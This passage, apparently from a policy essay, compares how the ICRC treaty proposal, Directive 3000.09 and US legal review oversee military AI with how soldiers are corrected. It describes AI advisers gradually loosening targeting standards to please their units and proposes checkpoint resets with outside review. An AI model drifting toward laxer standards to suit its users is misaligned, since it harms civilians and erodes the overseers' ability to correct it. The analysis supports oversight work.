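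This argument is strong for a weapon that learns in flight, but it applies less clearly to one that engineers retrain every month, because that weapon stays the same during each mission and people can test it between missions. The ICRC paper also leaves out AI advisers, and Directive 3000.09 appears to do the same, so neither clearly covers the kind of system that the language-model experiments most resemble.

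The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict or explain, and those that target people directly. The treaty would limit the types of target, area and duration of use for all other autonomous weapons, and allow them only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. The ICRC warns that without such a treaty, emerging patterns of use may become hard to reverse. This is a worry about norm drift among armies, since each country may treat what others already do as acceptable.

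The United Nations' 2023 New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Government experts have discussed the subject since 2016 and were still working on draft text in 2025. Countries disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and Just Security judged in late July 2026 that they had not met the agenda's main goals. The countries in the talks have affirmed that existing law applies to these weapons, so the rule of distinction binds those countries even without a new treaty.

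### Comparing the rules with home

Home could correct soldiers by providing a competing standard, someone to tell, a break from the unit, or consequences. The table shows which of these the rules provide for AI systems.

| Rule | Competing standard | Someone to tell | Break from the unit | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, in force | Yes: the version that officials approved | Partly: monitors and testers inside the Pentagon | No | Partly: officials can withhold approval |
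| US legal review, in force | Yes: the law of war | Partly: military lawyers | No | Partly: a substantial change cancels the legal approval |
| Senate committee's bill, proposed | Yes: duties that only Congress could relax | Yes: a central record of incidents | No | Partly: logs that investigators could use |
| ICRC's treaty, proposed | Yes: limits binding on countries | Partly: human supervisors | Slightly: limits on how long a weapon operates | Unclear: the ICRC paper sets accountability aside |

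The rules help most by supplying a competing standard. A unit in the field can't change the Pentagon's directive, so for that unit it is an outside standard. It isn't one for the Pentagon, which writes the directive and must now review it every year. The standard could fall a little with each review, though each revision would be an official decision and not norm drift. The law of war is much harder to change.

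The existing rules also provide channels for reporting problems, though mostly inside the same department and mostly for malfunctions. An officer who noticed that an AI adviser had become less strict might have no malfunction to report, because the software would be doing what everyone around him wanted. Ridenhour got a response by writing to people outside the Army. Secrecy about targeting software would make that harder, and an officer who described the problem to a journalist might break the law.

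A failed test can stop engineers from releasing a bad version of a model, even though it doesn't deter the model itself. Blocking a release this way may be a more dependable safeguard than the fear of punishment was in Afghanistan. The people who approve or ignore the model's conduct can still face discipline, as commanders do now.

No rule requires a system to spend time away from its unit. The ICRC's time limits come closest, but a weapon that stops after an hour begins its next mission with the same weights and saved notes. Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly if it misbehaves, but it does not require anyone to remove a system from the setting where it learned and check what has changed.

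For soldiers, a break by itself seems to have done little. Engineers could reset an AI system far more completely by restoring an earlier checkpoint and clearing its saved notes. An army could do this every few months, give the restored and current versions the same test scenes, and have people outside the unit decide which differences to keep. Engineers could keep lessons about the enemy, such as what a tank with tires on it looks like, in a separate dataset, have reviewers check it, and then train the restored version on that dataset alone.
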